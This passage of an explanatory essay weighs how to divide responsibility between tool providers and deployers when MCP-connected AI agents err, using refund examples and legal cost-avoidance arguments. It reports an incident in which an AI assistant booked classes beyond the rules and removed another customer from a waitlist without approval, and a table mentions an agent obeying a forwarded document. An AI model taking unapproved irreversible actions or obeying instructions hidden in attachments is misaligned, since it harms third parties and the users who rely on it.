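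Third, suppose the payment company's undocumented switch to cents turns a $150 refund that the shop owes into $1.50. The shop still owes the customer $148.50, even though only the payment company could have prevented the mistake. The shop can't send her to the payment company, because she has no agreement with that company about the refund. Whether the shop can recover its own costs from the payment company depends on their contract.

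### The case for putting more of the burden on providers

Providers know what their operations do, but a deployer that calls a remote server can't inspect its code. OpenAPI has no field for an operation's effects, so the deployer may have to guess whether the operation is reversible. An improvement by a provider also reaches all its customers. Suppose the payment company could add an idempotency key for $50,000, and 2,000 shops would otherwise spend $1,000 each on a workaround. The shops would spend $2 million in total, 40 times what the fix would cost the company.

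In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. By this reasoning, MCP's design goal of making servers easy to build is questionable if it moves the work to thousands of deployers who do it less well.

An Australian incident supports the argument. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. In response, ASD (2026) advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and review the agents' actions.

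That advice is reasonable, but the gym's other customers can't depend on every user following it. If the booking system accepted these changes through an ordinary customer's login, its operator could have prevented both by enforcing the time limit on its server and stopping one customer from changing another's place. A patient person with a web browser might have exploited the same weakness.

Heavy duties on providers would have drawbacks too. A volunteer who publishes a free MCP server might withdraw it if she became liable for every company that used it, which is a good reason for an exemption like the EU's. A large provider might refuse all calls from agents.

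### The case for putting more of the burden on deployers

Deployers choose the tools, combine them and decide how much freedom the agent gets. They also hold most of the facts about each case, and passing those facts to every provider would work against MCP's isolation between servers.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, published a post in favour of central control by the deploying company. The post describes developers connecting a dozen servers to their coding agents before the company's infrastructure team could ask a question. The foundation argues that the July release lets that team govern MCP as it governs its other systems. The foundation has an interest in presenting the release as ready for large companies, but the practical point is sound, because no single provider can tell that a company has connected twelve servers to one agent.

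This argument is weaker for a small deployer. A bank may have a team to audit server code and maintain a gateway, but a shop with four employees doesn't, and probably relies on its host's vendor for both. The vendor's default settings may then matter more than the shop's own policy. If the host issues refunds without confirmation by default, many small shops will never find the setting to change that.

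### Dividing responsibility by type of mistake

The two sides are partly arguing about different mistakes. When a refund goes wrong, the party best placed to prevent it depends on which fact was missing or ignored:

| Mistake | Who could prevent it most easily | How |
|---|---|---|
| The amount changes from dollars to cents, but the definition doesn't | Payment company | Update the definition and rename the field |
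| Another shop's agent refunds order 8812 | Payment company | Check that the order belongs to the caller |
| A refund is paid twice after a timeout | Payment company, then the shop | The company offers an idempotency key, and the shop's client uses it |
| The customer's total reaches $530 | Shop | Keep a ledger and apply the limit |
| The agent obeys a forwarded document | Shop or its host's vendor | Separate what the customer typed from what she attached |

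Under this division, providers are responsible for the accuracy of their descriptions, access to their records, and safe ways to repeat a call or check its outcome. Deployers remain responsible for the purpose, company limits and the choice of tools. This works better than making one party responsible for everything, because each already has the facts it needs to carry out its duties.

Responsibility is hardest to divide in the case of the timeout, because neither party alone can prevent the second payment. If the company offers a key and the shop's client ignores it, the shop should bear the loss. If the company offers neither a key nor a way to look up the outcome, it has left the shop to guess whether the first payment went through.

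A contract can make this division enforceable before any law does. The shop could ask for advance notice of changes to a tool's definition, a promise not to change the unit used for amounts, and compensation for losses caused by an inaccurate description. But a shop with four employees will usually have to accept the payment company's standard terms. It can still check which providers offer an idempotency key and an outcome lookup, and keep the refund tool away from its agent if none offers both.
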